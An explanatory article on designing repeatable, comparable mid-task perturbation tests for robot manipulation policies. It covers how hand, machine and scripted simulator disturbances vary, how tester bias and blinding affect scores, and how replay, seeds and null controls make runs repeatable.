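# Making mid-task perturbation tests of robot policies repeatable and comparable

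## What a mid-task perturbation test consists of

A robot policy is a learned program that turns camera images, readings of the robot's joints and often a written instruction into robot movements. Most policies learn from demonstrations, which are recordings of the robot doing a task correctly, usually with a person steering it. *RoboChallenge* (Yakefu, Xie et al., 2025) describes a service that lets outside researchers test policies on ten real robots over the internet. The service supplies up to 1,000 demonstrations per task, and researchers use them to train an existing policy further before the test. Many current policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), made by taking a model that already relates pictures to text and training it to output robot actions.

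A rollout is one attempt at a task, from the starting arrangement to success or the time limit. The success rate is the share of rollouts that end in success, so a policy that succeeds in 40 of 50 rollouts scores 80%.

Many policies predict a short sequence of actions, called an action chunk, and the robot executes several of them before the policy receives a new image. *CALVIN-MAX* (Pakdamansavoji, 2026) compares ten policies. One of them, a VLA named X-VLA, predicts 30 actions and executes 20 before receiving a new image, while four others execute only one. During X-VLA's 20 actions, changes on the table cannot affect the commands sent to the arm.

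A mid-task perturbation test deliberately changes something after the policy has begun to act and records whether the robot still completes the task. An ordinary evaluation changes nothing once the robot has started. For example, an arm is told to pick up a block from a table. Just before the descending gripper reaches the block, the block moves 6 cm to one side and stays there. To succeed, the arm has to change course and grasp the block in its new place before time runs out.

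CALVIN-MAX includes a test of this kind in a simulator, a program that computes the physics of the scene and draws the camera images. The block moves 6 cm as soon as the gripper comes within 6 cm of it, though the two distances are separate settings. *Addressing the Orchestration Gap in Generalist Robots via Physical Agency* (2026) describes a similar test on a physical robot. The robot is told to pick up a roll of tape, the tape is moved during the reach, and the robot succeeds only if it grasps the tape at its new position.

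### Before the first action, or during the motion

Most robustness tests change the world earlier, at reset, the step that returns the robot and objects to their starting arrangement before each rollout. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) alters LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated manipulation tasks, before the robot's first action. It varies the object layout, camera viewpoint, robot's starting posture, instruction wording, lighting, background textures and image noise, then sorts the altered tasks into difficulty levels. In one kind of layout change, the target object starts at a shifted position and angle.

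If the block is moved at reset, it sits 6 cm from its usual place from the start, and the policy computes every action from images of the changed scene. The test measures whether the policy can work in an arrangement that may differ from those in its demonstrations. Fei and colleagues found that the performance of several policies dropped little when extra objects were on the table but a great deal when the target was somewhere else. They suspect that these policies had learned where the target usually is more than what it is.

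A block that moves during the reach poses a different problem, because the robot is already moving on old information. That information remains in predicted actions that the robot has not yet executed, in the arm's position and speed and, for policies that keep earlier images, in memory. In *LIBERO-MAX*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) count the queued actions that the robot still executes after the change, a number they call stale-action exposure. Its median was two for the VLA π0.5 and seven for two other policies. If a policy executes chunks of 20 actions and the block moves just after a new chunk begins, the arm keeps heading for the block's old position for nearly the whole chunk.

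The earlier motion can also help, since the arm has already covered part of the distance. Zhang and colleagues saw this with a camera shift, which hurt each of the three policies they compared less when it came mid-task than when it was present from the start. Old information does not explain every failure either. In an exploratory count over ten policies, Pakdamansavoji found that the arm passed through the block's old position in only 27 of 150 failures after a target moved, so in most failures it was not simply reaching for where the block had been. A score from a change at reset therefore cannot replace a mid-task score, and the mid-task score will not necessarily be the lower one.

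### The parts of a test

Anyone who runs a mid-task perturbation test makes seven decisions, whether or not they write them down: what changes, when, by how much, who or what makes the change, whether it lasts, which run serves as the comparison, and what counts as success.

The test can change the objects, the scene, the sensors, the robot or the instruction. CALVIN-MAX covers all of these. It moves blocks, shifts the camera, adds noise to the images, pushes the arm by 5 or 10 cm, makes a held block slip from the gripper, and replaces the instruction with a new goal. What counts as a good response depends on what changed. If the camera shifts, the block is still where it was, so the arm should carry on, perhaps with a correction, but if the block moves, the arm should abandon its path.

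The onset is the moment of the change. A rule can determine it, such as a set distance between gripper and block. CALVIN-MAX has six such rules, ranging from the start of the instruction through first contact to the placing of a held block. A person can also judge the onset by eye. In *PRTS* (2026), a human interrupts after the robot "has already formed an intent or started executing a substep", which leaves a wide window for the onset.

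The magnitude, or size of the change, is 6 cm for the block. This distance doesn't fully describe the change, because moving the block 6 cm in one direction may put it where many demonstrations had it, while moving it the same distance in the opposite direction may put it where none did. Camera shifts pose another difficulty. CALVIN's main camera is about 4 m from the table and has a narrow field of view, so rotating it by less than one degree noticeably changes the picture. Pakdamansavoji therefore set the size of each shift by how many pixels the picture moved.

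Delivery is how the change is made. A simulator script can move the block to its new place between one time step and the next. On a real table, something has to carry it there. In *ARSTAG* (2026), an operator moves a brick or a screw while the arm is working, so a hand may appear in the camera images along with the intended change.

Changes also differ in how long they last, so tests can differ even when each single displacement is the same size. Zhang and colleagues make each change once and leave it in place until the rollout ends. Pakdamansavoji adds a transient version, in which the block goes back to its old place 2 to 20 steps later. *Asynchronous Robot Policies* (2026) uses repeated bumps, under which one policy succeeded in 12.7% of rollouts and another in 44.7%.

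A success rate after the change means little without a comparison run. When the target object jumps 5 cm during the task, again in *Asynchronous Robot Policies*, the first policy succeeds in 9.5% of rollouts and the second in 51.5%. Without the jump they succeed in 83.2% and 89.4%, so the policies were close until the object moved. The control here is the undisturbed run (Base). A second control, the changed-from-start run (Pre), has the block in its new place when the instruction begins. It helps separate the difficulty of the new place from the difficulty of a move during the reach, which the mid-task run (Mid) adds. Some published tests have no comparison run. The recordings in *ARSTAG* are a selection, separate from its 40 scored trials, and *PRTS* calls its interruptions qualitative stress tests and gives no success rates, so both show that recovery can happen but not how often.

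The last decision is how to judge success. In simulation, a function compares object positions with thresholds, which people usually set by hand. *SPECOLA* (2026) examines a task in which the robot drops a chocolate pudding into a basket. One rollout passed by 0.056 mm and another failed by 14.9 mm, although the outcomes differed by less than the pudding's width. Success also depends on the time limit. *LIBERO-RECOVER* (2026) allows 520 control steps, and CALVIN allows 360 for each instruction. Changing the limit can greatly change the score. The policy 3D Diffuser Actor completed on average 1.9 of CALVIN's five consecutive instructions under the 360-step limit. It completed 3.6 when Pakdamansavoji gave it 1,200 steps, on a smaller sample of 100 sequences.

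Moving the block can also make the judging function give a wrong result. CALVIN's function checks whether the robot has pushed a block by comparing the block's current position with its position when the instruction began. If the experimenter moves the block 6 cm, the function can register a push that the robot never made. Pakdamansavoji therefore updates the reference position when the experimenter moves the block.

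A yes-or-no verdict doesn't show how far a failed attempt got, so Yakefu and colleagues also award points for stages. When the task is to open a drawer, the robot earns two points for reaching the drawer, three for turning the gripper toward the handle, four for pulling the drawer open and one for returning the arm.

### Two laboratories, one policy

A test is repeatable if the same team gets the same result again with the same set-up. It is reproducible if a different team gets that result by following the written protocol. *Artifact Review and Badging*, the scheme under which the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) labels research that others have checked, has always tied repeatability to the same team. ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) swapped the two terms for results obtained by a different team, so "reproduced" now means with the same set-up and "replicated" means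 with a different one. Older computing papers may use these two terms the other way round. ACM's definitions also require agreement "with stated precision", so a laboratory has to say how close two results must be to count as the same.

Real robots can meet the first standard, at least for averages over many tasks. *RoboDojo* (2026) tested three policies three times each on 18 physical tasks, and the standard deviation of each policy's overall success rate was at most 1.3 percentage points. There is little evidence on the second standard. *Benchmarking Real-World Robotic Manipulation through Stochastic Challenges* (2026) describes rebuilding the same scenes in laboratories in two countries, but one researcher rebuilt them in both, so the experiment could not show how much two teams would differ. *ArmnetBench v0.1* (2026) does not answer the question either, because it ran each task at only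 one robot station.

Suppose laboratories A and B test the same policy on identical arms, and both truthfully write, "we moved the block 6 cm during the reach". The table gives one way they could still differ on each part of the test.

| Part of the test | Laboratory A | Laboratory B | Why the scores can differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | The block slides without turning | The block slides and turns 45° | In B the gripper may have to rotate as well as move sideways |
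| When | The gripper is 6 cm from the block | The gripper is 18 cm from the block | In B the arm has more distance left in which to correct |
| How much | 6 cm toward the spot most common in the demonstrations | 6 cm toward the edge of the table | The distance is equal, but the policy has less practice with B's new position |
| Delivery | A motorised platform carries the block | A person pushes the block | In B a hand can hide the block or appear in the images |
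| Persistence | The block stays in its new place | The person puts it back two seconds later | In B the actions left over from before the move may be correct again |
| Comparison run | The block never moves | The block starts in its new place | The two laboratories subtract from different baselines |
| Success | A lift within 30 seconds | A lift before the operator gives up on the attempt | A slow recovery may count in one laboratory and not in the other |

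Published tests already differ in several of these ways. CALVIN-MAX and LIBERO-MAX use almost the same name for the rule, but CALVIN-MAX makes its change when the gripper is 6 cm away and LIBERO-MAX when it is 18 cm away. *ArmnetBench v0.1* lists operator-dependent stopping decisions and unrecorded object positions among its uncontrolled factors.

The reported loss in success rate depends on the comparison run. Suppose the policy succeeds in 90% of rollouts when the block never moves, 70% when the block starts in its new place, and 60% when it moves during the reach. Laboratory A, which compares against the first condition, reports a loss of 30 percentage points, and laboratory B, which compares against the second, reports a loss of 10, even if every other row of the table is identical for both.

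Yakefu and colleagues measured how much the person running a test can shift the score by placing objects differently at reset, though not by moving them mid-task. In their experience, the same policy, task and props could go from 0% success to 100%, or the reverse. They gave two tasks to three kinds of tester: the people who had collected the demonstrations, newcomers who had only read the instructions, and the developers of the policies. The newcomers' results were less stable. The developers got better scores because they kept placing the objects where earlier rollouts had gone well, although the placements looked random. Yakefu and colleagues now overlay an image from a demonstration on the live camera picture, and the tester shifts the objects until the two match. This fixes the scene before the first action, but any later move of the block still depends on the tester's hand.

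## Perturbing a physical robot by hand or by machine

The easiest way to move the block on a real table is by hand, which requires no setup and works on almost any object. But a person never pushes it quite the same way twice, and two people may interpret the same instruction differently.

### What varies when a person makes the change

The timing of a push by hand varies because the arm keeps moving while the person reacts. Suppose the protocol asks for a push when the gripper is 6 cm from the block, and the gripper approaches at 20 cm per second. Pushing 0.2 seconds early or late changes that distance to 10 cm or 2 cm. The person also can't see when the policy last received an image. In *Back to the Familiar Future* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which tests a method for helping a VLA recover after a disturbance, the real arm executes eight actions before the policy receives another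 image. At ten actions per second, the rate in *ARSTAG*, that takes 0.8 seconds. Two pushes at the same gripper distance can therefore leave the arm acting on the old scene for almost no time or for most of a second.

Distance varies because people judge it by eye and a block can keep sliding after the hand lets go. Direction depends partly on where the person stands. When pushing the block away from themselves, someone facing the robot across the table moves it toward the robot's base, while someone standing next to the robot moves it away from the base. These can be very different tests. Faris, Tadeja and Forni (2025), in *A Virtual Mechanical Interaction Layer Enables Resilient Human-to-Robot Object Handovers*, built a controller for an arm that takes objects from a person's hand. They report that it struggles when the object is too close to the robot's body or the arm's joints are near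 their limits.

A hand also takes time to move an object. *HyperSim* (Dong, Luo et al., 2026) trains policies mostly on simulated data and runs them on a humanoid robot whose cameras deliver ten images per second. At that rate, a 0.3-second push appears in about three images and a 1.5-second push in about fifteen. The slower push gives the policy a chance to follow the block as it moves, but keeps the hand in the scene five times as long.

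When an operator moves the target by hand, the hand is also a disturbance. The robot in ARSTAG has one camera on its head and one on each wrist, so an operator's arm can hide the object from one camera but not another. The ARSTAG policies learned from simulated demonstrations in which a program does the task and no operator reaches in. When a person moves the target, these policies face both a moved object and an unfamiliar hand, and either could cause a failure.

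The person's knowledge matters too. Someone who moves the object mid-task can watch the arm and choose a push that suits the policy, which gives them even more opportunity to favour it than the developers had when they placed objects at reset for Yakefu and colleagues.

### Two people, one policy, 69% and 31%

In a hypothetical test, a policy recovers from every shift up to 6 cm and from none beyond it. Two testers, Ana and Ben, each try to move a block "about 6 cm". Ana's shifts average 5 cm and Ben's average 7 cm. Both have a standard deviation of 2 cm, so about two thirds of each person's shifts fall within 2 cm of that person's average.

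If the shifts follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, the expected score is

score = Φ((6 − average) / standard deviation),

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below a point z standard deviations above its average. For Ana this is Φ(0.5), or 69%. For Ben it is Φ(−0.5), or 31%. Both have counted honestly, and the policy was the same throughout.

Running more trials makes Ana's 69% and Ben's 31% more precise but doesn't bring them closer together. Steadier hands can widen the gap. If both people practise until their standard deviation is 0.5 cm but keep their old averages, Ana reports 98% and Ben 2%. The spread alone also affects the result. Someone who averages 5 cm like Ana, but with a standard deviation of 4 cm, would report 60%.

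Real policies probably don't have such a sharp limit. Suppose the chance of recovery is 50% at 6 cm and falls gradually around that point, following a normal curve with a standard deviation of 2 cm. The two scores then move a little closer together, to 64% and 36%.

Comparisons are most distorted when different people test different policies. If Ana tests one copy of this policy and Ben tests another under a different name, Ana's copy appears to be 38 percentage points better than Ben's.

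### How published tests describe the push

In Dong and colleagues' test, a human operator "abruptly alters the target object's state" while the policy runs. The description gives no distance, direction or timing, and "state" could mean the object's position, its angle or both. The target is a small object in a deep bin, so the operator has to reach past the bin's walls with a hand or a tool. This limits the possible pushes in a way that a reader can't reconstruct.

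Other parts of the same study are much more exact. Dong and colleagues test every policy on the same 20 starting scenes, with the same object positions and distracting objects. They also specify the disturbances they add to their simulated training data. When the gripper comes within a set distance of the target, the target moves 2 to 20 cm along each of two horizontal directions (about 2.8 to 28 cm in total) and can turn to any angle. This happens at most three times per demonstration. On the real robot, the policies trained on such disturbances did better on first attempts than the policy trained without them (60% against 25%), but it is unknown whether the operator pushed equally hard in both cases.

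ARSTAG gives a little more detail. An operator moves a cone to another position before the gripper touches it. An arrow on the photograph shows the direction of the move, and a dashed circle marks the old position. The reaching arm then withdraws, and the robot's other arm completes the grasp. A reader could stage a similar perturbation from this but could not repeat it exactly.

In their real-robot trials, Shin and colleagues displace either the gripper or the target object, and the object has to stay visible, within the robot's reach and inside the workspace. These limits rule out the largest shifts, but on an ordinary table they allow shifts of both 2 cm and 20 cm. They don't report the sizes of the real shifts or who or what makes them. In their simulated tests, the object moves 1 to 6 cm and the gripper 4 to 10 cm, and every method faces the same perturbations.

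This affects how much can be concluded from their smaller differences. One component of their method chooses which imagined future image should guide the robot. The robot succeeded in 50 of 90 real trials when this component was trained only in simulation, and in 55 of 90 after some real-world tuning. In the Ana and Ben example, an average shift only 3 to 4 mm shorter would raise Ana's score by about the same amount.

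Faris and colleagues come closest to a repeatable protocol, although their robot runs a hand-designed controller, not a learned policy. A person holds an object, and the robot always starts from the same pose. Immediately after the robot starts moving, the person shifts or turns the object once. They made 20 runs for each of four objects and each kind of movement, 160 in all. The person chooses the size and direction of the movement, moving the object "randomly", but they report how far it moved.

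### How much people's movements vary

Those measurements show what one simple instruction produces. The person wears a headset that tracks the hand, and the controller calculates the object's position from the hand's. The table gives averages, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Object | Path length when asked to shift it | Turn when asked to shift it | Turn when asked to turn it |
|---|---|---|---|
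| Cardboard box | 52.8 cm (18.7) | 12.7° (5.5) | 30.9° (6.5) |
| Banana | 42.6 cm (12.7) | 16.4° (8.1) | 43.3° (11.0) |
| Spoon | 39.3 cm (12.3) | 14.0° (5.5) | 52.2° (24.4) |
| Plastic cup | 53.4 cm (19.5) | 9.9° (3.7) | 40.4° (11.7) |

For each object, the standard deviation of the path length is 30% to 36% of the average. This is about the same as in the invented example, where the 2 cm spread is 40% of Ana's average and 29% of Ben's. The average also differs between objects, from 39 cm for the spoon to 53 cm for the cup, although the instruction was the same. Shifting an object also turned it by 10° to 16° on average, so a test described as "the object moves sideways" is partly a test of rotation.

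The path lengths overstate how far the object's centre moved. The controller attaches three imaginary points to the object by 45 cm links, and the path is the distance travelled by whichever point moved furthest, which includes any wobble and some of the turning. The person was also supposed to vary the movement, so the spread doesn't show how accurately someone could reproduce a 6 cm shift if they tried.

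Faris and colleagues point out that the robot takes longer when the object moves further. They compare their approach times with those of earlier systems tested with the same one-movement protocol, for example 3.4 seconds against 8.2 seconds for turning a cardboard box. The comparison includes times and success rates but not how far the earlier testers moved their objects, so differences in that distance may explain some of the gap.

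Faris and colleagues also had 16 other people make the movement. Each person saw a demonstration and then moved the box in a single stroke, three times under each of four conditions. With the fast controller and the headset's graphics switched on, the robot succeeded in 98% of runs and took 4.9 seconds on average, compared with 100% and 4.8 seconds in the earlier runs with the box. Nine participants had worked with robots before, and experience did not correlate significantly with the results.

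The choice of tester can matter even when testers report similar scores, because a system that nearly always succeeds can't show differences between them. If the imaginary policy recovered from shifts up to 12 cm instead of 6 cm, Ana would score it above 99.9% and Ben 99.4%, and nobody would notice that Ben pushes 2 cm further. The difference between testers appears when their pushes fall near the policy's limit, which is where a mid-task test is most informative.

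### Making hand-made changes more alike

The simplest way to make a hand perturbation more repeatable is to mark on the table where the block should go. A grid, or outlines of the block's start and end positions, sets the distance, direction and final angle as accurately as the person places the block. A strip of wood taped to the table as a stop is more accurate, since the person can slide the block until it touches. The marks have to stay on the table in the control runs too, because they are visible to the policy's cameras. A team that already uses a fixed list of starting scenes, as Dong and colleagues do, can add an end position to each scene and use the same pairs for every policy.

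A program that reads the arm's position can sound a tone at a chosen gripper distance, and the person moves the block when they hear it. People respond with a delay, so the tone has to come early. If the gripper moves at 20 cm per second and the delay is between 0.2 and 0.4 seconds, a tone at 12 cm leads to pushes when the gripper is 4 to 8 cm away, a narrower range than the 2 to 10 cm in the earlier example. The same tone doesn't suit a policy that moves the arm at 40 cm per second, because the gripper covers 8 to 16 cm during the delay and may reach the block before the person does. Logging when the block actually moved shows how closely the person followed the intended timing.

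People will still not move the block exactly as intended, so it helps to record the actual shift. An overhead camera can film a printed pattern stuck to the block, and software can compare the pattern's position just before the hand arrives and just after it leaves. The same video shows how far the block turned, how long the push lasted and in how many frames the hand hid the block.

Sorting the trials by achieved shift would settle the disagreement between Ana and Ben. Their total scores would still differ, but both would find that the policy recovers below 6 cm and fails above it. The shift has to be measured reasonably accurately. If the measurement error has a standard deviation of 1 cm, a true shift of 5.5 cm will be measured as more than 6 cm in 31% of cases, and the limit will look blurred.

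Reports should also specify whether a distance is path length or displacement, because a block that moves 5 cm and back has a path of 10 cm and a displacement of zero. Measuring tools can fail too. Faris and colleagues' headset could not track objects, so they relied on the tracked palm and the known dimensions of the four objects, and they excluded runs in which the tracking broke down.

A null control measures the effect of the hand itself. The person follows the usual procedure, reaching in on cue and taking hold of the block, but lets go without moving it. Suppose a policy succeeds in 90% of undisturbed runs, 80% of null-control runs and 60% of runs with a real shift. The hand alone then accounts for 10 of the 30 percentage points lost, and the shift for the other 20. Without the null control, the whole loss would look like an inability to cope with moving objects. A simpler way to reduce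 the hand's effect is to push the block with a thin rod or pull it with a string from outside the camera's view, though a string mostly limits the test to one direction.

Blinding means that the person who moves the object doesn't know which policy is running. A script picks the policy for each run at random, shows that person only a run number, and reveals the policy names after the last run.

A policy's success rate can depend on whether a disturbance is random or deliberate. Jian, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Skill Learning for Robust Manipulation*, simulated two robot arms at one table. One arm had to pick up a block and take it to a goal, and the other could get in its way. When the second arm moved at random, an ordinarily trained policy succeeded in slightly more than 64% of attempts. After they trained the second arm to interfere, the same policy succeeded in about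 30%.

They also trained a policy against the interfering arm. It did slightly worse than the ordinary policy when the arm moved randomly, but about 20 percentage points better when the arm's movements were meant to make it fail. The ranking of the two policies therefore depended on the kind of disturbance. Disturbances by a human operator who hopes for a particular result may fall somewhere between random and deliberate.

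Blinding can fail on a real robot because policies often move in recognisable ways, one jerky and another smooth, so the operator may work out which is which. Asking the operator to guess the policy after each run is a simple check. If the guesses are right much more often than chance, the blinding has failed, and the report should say so. Sometimes blinding is impossible. In the user study by Faris and colleagues, each participant met the four conditions in a different order, which protects against practice effects, but participants could see whether the graphics were on. Their instructions also differed with the slower controller, when they were told to wait for the robot and then bring the object to it.

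Leaving the operator few choices may be more effective. If the script also sets the end position, an operator who recognises the policy can influence only the speed and exact moment of the push.

**Several perturbers.** Having more than one person make the changes is the only one of these remedies that directly shows how much the result depends on the person. It works if every person tests every policy. Suppose a second policy recovers from shifts up to 7 cm, 1 cm more than the first. The scores are then:

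| | Policy with a 6 cm limit | Policy with a 7 cm limit |
|---|---|---|
| Ana (average shift 5 cm) | 69% | 84% |
| Ben (average shift 7 cm) | 31% | 50% |

Ana's and Ben's scores for each policy differ widely, but both score the 7 cm policy higher, by 15 and 19 points. If Ana tested only the 6 cm policy and Ben only the 7 cm policy, the scores would be 69% and 50%, and the worse policy would rank first. Assigning each policy to one person saves no robot time over having each person do half of the runs for every policy, and it can reverse the ranking.

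The scores should also appear separately for each tester. The first policy scores 50% when both testers' results are pooled, which hides their disagreement. Two testers are enough to reveal a large difference like this, but they give only a rough idea of how much a third would differ.

### Letting a machine make the change

A machine can take over some of these tasks from the person. Which parts of the change it repeats depends on the machine.

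Jian and colleagues built an interfering arm to train tougher policies, an early example of automatic disturbance in manipulation, though it existed only in simulation. The arm learned to push the block off the table or to hold itself between the robot and the block. It would be poorly suited to measurement because they deliberately set no limit on the size of its movements, and it chose each movement in response to what it observed. Two policies that behave differently would therefore meet different disturbances from the same program. This is useful for finding weaknesses, but the scores can't be tied to a disturbance of a known size in centimetres.

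A real second arm that follows a fixed program is better for comparison because it can closely repeat its own path and speed. The block's movement is less certain, because a push slightly off centre also turns the block, and a worn or dusty table changes how far it slides. An arm that grips the block and carries it into place avoids this, but it takes longer and obstructs more of the view than a hand. It also can't safely enter the space around the tested gripper at the last moment, so it suits early changes better than late ones. Robots with two arms may not have one to spare. In the ARSTAG recording, the policy used the other arm to recover.

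**The robot's own motors.** Some disturbances need no extra hardware. Jian and colleagues tested a real robot claw that had to turn an object by at least 180°, and they disturbed it by altering the commands to its joints:

command sent = policy's command + α × disturbance.

The policy's command and the disturbance each lie between −1 and 1 for every joint. The parameter α sets the largest disturbance, so at α = 0.8 a random disturbance can change a command by up to 0.8 in either direction. With random disturbances up to this size, the real claw succeeded in about 94% of attempts with the specially trained policy and about 82% with an ordinary one.

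A computer can store the random numbers and replay the same sequence for every policy. But a report that gives only the amplitude α omits how the disturbance was chosen, which can change the result. At α = 0.5, the ordinary policy succeeded in 88% of attempts when the disturbance was random and in 2% when an opponent trained to cause failure chose it. The same approach could produce the gripper shifts that Shin and colleagues used, since a program can command the arm to move 5 cm to the side before handing control back to the policy, but it can't reproduce tests in which an object is moved.

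**Motorised platforms and conveyors.** A moving platform or conveyor can move the object in place of a person's hand. Jian and colleagues fixed a motor under the object that the claw turned. The motor recorded the object's angle and returned it to the starting position before each attempt. They used the motor only for recording and resetting, but a similar one could also turn the object by a set angle during an attempt.

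A motorised platform does the same for sideways shifts. It repeats the distance, direction and speed of its own movement, and a program can start it from the arm's position without a human delay. Its main weakness is that the block may not move with it. A platform that moves 6 cm in 0.3 seconds, speeding up for the first half and slowing down for the second, accelerates at about 2.7 metres per second squared. A block with a friction coefficient of 0.5 stays in place, because it starts to slip only at about 4.9. If the platform has only 0.2 seconds, the acceleration rises to 6 and the block slides. The block may then not move the full 6 cm, so it is worth filming even when a machine moves the platform.

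A platform also moves any other objects on it, so the scene changes differently than if only the target moved. Putting the target on its own small plate avoids this, but the plate is then visible in the scene and should be there in every control run.

A conveyor belt repeats speed well, and one running at 10 cm per second for 0.6 seconds shifts a block 6 cm. If the belt keeps running, the block moves steadily and predictably, so a policy may succeed by aiming ahead of it. That success does not show that the policy can cope with one sudden shift.

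**Lights, covers and altered images.** Changes to what the robot sees are easier to automate than changes to where things are. In *Adapting Vision-Language-Action Models to Unknown Visual Disruptions During Execution*, Lee, Seo and colleagues (2026) tested a method that lets a policy adjust itself when its images suddenly get worse. The method uses the unexecuted part of the previous action chunk as a guide to what the policy was going to do before the disruption. They disrupted a real robot while it was working, digitally by adding blur and fog to the camera images, and physically by switching off the lights or covering a camera. With blur or fog, the method raised average task progress from 0.46 to 0.61. With the lights off or a camera covered, progress rose from 0.51 to 0.62.

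Software can add the same fog at the same step of every run, and another laboratory can repeat this with the same code. A lamp is either on or off, and a relay can time the switch precisely, but the resulting darkness depends on the room. Windows, other lamps and a camera that automatically brightens its picture all affect what the policy receives, so "lights off" could mean a dim image in one laboratory and an almost black one in another. Laboratories could detect this difference by measuring the brightness of the camera images before and after the switch. Covering the whole lens gives a more consistent result, while covering half of it depends on how somebody places the cover.

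Digital changes are the most repeatable, but they leave out physical effects. Software that darkens an image does not reproduce the noise of a real camera in a dark room unless somebody models it. Lee and colleagues used different disruptions in their digital and physical tests, so their similar results don't show whether software fog or blur can replace a physical change.

| Way of making the change | What it repeats well | What still varies |
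|---|---|---|
| Hand, with marks and a cue | End position, and roughly the moment | Speed, the hand in the images |
| Second arm, fixed program | Its own path, speed and start | How the block turns and slides, what the arm hides |
| Motorised platform | Distance, direction, speed and start | Slipping, and whatever else stands on the platform |
| Conveyor | Speed and running time | Slipping, and where on the belt the block starts |
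| Altered joint commands | The exact sequence of commands | How the motors respond under load |
| Lamp on a relay | The moment and the lamp's state | Other light in the room, the camera's adjustment |
| Image altered by software | The moment and the change to the image | How closely it resembles a physical change |

With either method, a team can check how consistently it delivers the perturbation before testing a policy. With the robot switched off, the person or machine makes the same 6 cm shift 20 times while a camera records the result. The team can then report the average shift, the standard deviation and the typical rotation in one line. If Ana and Ben had done this first, they would have found the 2 cm difference between their averages before either scored a policy.

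## Scripting a perturbation in a simulator

A script in a simulator can move a block exactly 6 cm at the same step of every run, which neither Ana nor Ben could do by hand. It is harder to make the rest of the run repeat just as exactly, and to ensure that after the move the robot can still do the task and the program can still judge the result correctly.

### The steps of a scripted change

A simulator works in a loop. The policy, or its queue of earlier predictions, supplies an action, the simulator computes how the arm and the objects move over the next fraction of a second, and the loop starts again. A script changes the world between two turns of this loop. Pakdamansavoji does it in this order:

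1. Start from the original arrangement and execute the recorded actions of the undisturbed run up to the onset.
2. Load the policy's internal state (queued actions and remembered images) as it was at that moment.
3. Make the change.
4. Recompute which objects are touching.
5. Update the stored scene that the judging function uses for comparison.
6. Hand control back to the policy, which first executes any actions left in its queue.

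To move a block, the script overwrites its position and angle. It should also set the block's velocity to zero, because otherwise a block that was already sliding may keep sliding from its new position.

Moving the arm takes more work because a low-level controller constantly drives the joints toward a target position. If a script shifted only the arm, the controller could pull it back. Pakdamansavoji's script therefore resets the joints to angles that put the gripper in the shifted position, sets their velocity to zero and shifts the controller's target by the same amount. If the gripper is holding a block, the block moves with it.

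A script can instead apply a force and let the simulator compute the motion. Suppose it pushes a 100 g block with a force of 1 newton for 0.1 seconds. The block slides about 5.2 cm before it stops if the friction coefficient between block and table is 0.5, and about 7.8 cm if it is 0.4. The motion looks more natural than a jump, but the same push moves an object different distances in simulators with slightly different friction settings. Researchers who perturb with a force should therefore measure and report how far the object moved.

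The order of the steps matters because a simulator keeps a list of which objects are touching. After a script moves a block, that list describes the old scene until the simulator runs its collision detection again. Pakdamansavoji found that his own program checked the changed scenes before refreshing the list. The corrected check would have rejected 13 of the 867 scenes it had accepted for FLOWER, one of the VLAs he tested. Refreshing the list doesn't separate objects that overlap. If the script puts a block partly inside another, the simulator forces them apart at the next step, sometimes violently, so the script has to choose a free spot.

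The handover in step 6 is also easy to get wrong, because evaluation programs usually reset the policy when a run begins. A reset empties the queue and erases the memory, so the policy immediately plans from an image of the changed scene. Pakdamansavoji measured the queue's effect by emptying it on purpose. When the change affected only what the policy could see, such as noise in the camera images, X-VLA did 4.7 percentage points worse without its queue, which held actions planned from clean images. After physical changes, such as a moved block, FLOWER did 2.3 points better without its queue, although with only 130 cases the true effect could be anywhere from 2.3 points worse to 7.1 points better. A script that accidentally clears the queue could therefore raise or lower the score.

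### Why the same script can give different runs

In CALVIN, running to the onset once, saving the simulator's state and starting every later version from that save is not accurate enough. The state that CALVIN reports leaves out the velocities of the joints and objects, the internal logic of the buttons and the arm controller's target position. Pakdamansavoji found that a restored state drifts by up to 1 cm, which is a sixth of a 6 cm shift and possibly enough to turn a good grasp into a miss.

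He therefore replays every action from the original arrangement, each time in a new simulator process. In LIBERO-MAX, Zhang and colleagues also replay the recorded actions from the starting state, and their program checks that the two action sequences match up to the change. Replaying adds computing time. If the change comes in the fifth of CALVIN's consecutive instructions, the simulator may have to repeat more than 1,000 steps to reach it, though the policy doesn't need to run during the replay.

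Once the policy is back in control, its own randomness can make runs differ. A diffusion policy, for example, refines random numbers into a movement, so the same image can lead to different actions. Computers draw these numbers from a sequence determined by a starting value, the seed. If each run has only one seed, a run that asks the policy for one extra action gets different random numbers for every later request. Pakdamansavoji sets the random numbers separately for each request, based on the test case, so a replayed run draws the same actions. He ran the null controls for one diffusion policy, MoDE, on three copies of the program that serves it, and all twelve matched their undisturbed runs exactly.

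Randomness can also enter before the run starts. CALVIN's program for choosing instruction sequences can give different results depending on how the computer schedules its processes. Pakdamansavoji generated the list of 1,000 sequences once and reused it for every policy.

Training seeds can also affect the result. MoDE's developers released three versions trained with different seeds, and Pakdamansavoji ran each on the same 486 cases to estimate the effect of making a physical change mid-task instead of at the start of the instruction. The estimates ranged from +0.9 to −5.7 percentage points, and none differed clearly from zero. Exact replay makes the result for one trained version repeatable, but another version of the same policy can still give a different result.

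A null control tests the whole procedure by running it without changing anything. Pakdamansavoji did this 293 times across ten policies and compared each run with its undisturbed counterpart at every step. The simulator state matched bit for bit in 283 runs, and the policy succeeded and failed on the same instructions in 290. The three runs with different outcomes came from GR-1 (two) and UniVLA (one).

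Pakdamansavoji traced all ten mismatches to the step that recomputes contacts. When he repeated the ten runs without it, they all matched exactly. The real test needs this step, because without it the simulator would not have the correct contacts for a moved block. The null control revealed the problem because he kept the step there too. A null control that only let the policy continue would probably have matched every time, and the problem would have gone unnoticed.

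In the null control, the outcome changed in 3 of 293 runs, or about 1%, while the policies lost between 4.4 and 9.9 points after a real change. The error in the real test could be higher than 1%, because a null control can't reveal errors that occur only when something moves. A single mismatch also has a larger effect in a small sample. In a separate set of 30 null cases per policy, one UniVLA run ended differently, which changed UniVLA's score by 3.3 points.

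These checks show repeatability but not reproducibility, because Pakdamansavoji used one type of graphics processor throughout. Different processors can round numbers differently, and a tiny difference can grow once the gripper touches a block. A second laboratory should therefore expect similar success rates, but not necessarily identical runs.

### Checking that the changed scene is a fair test

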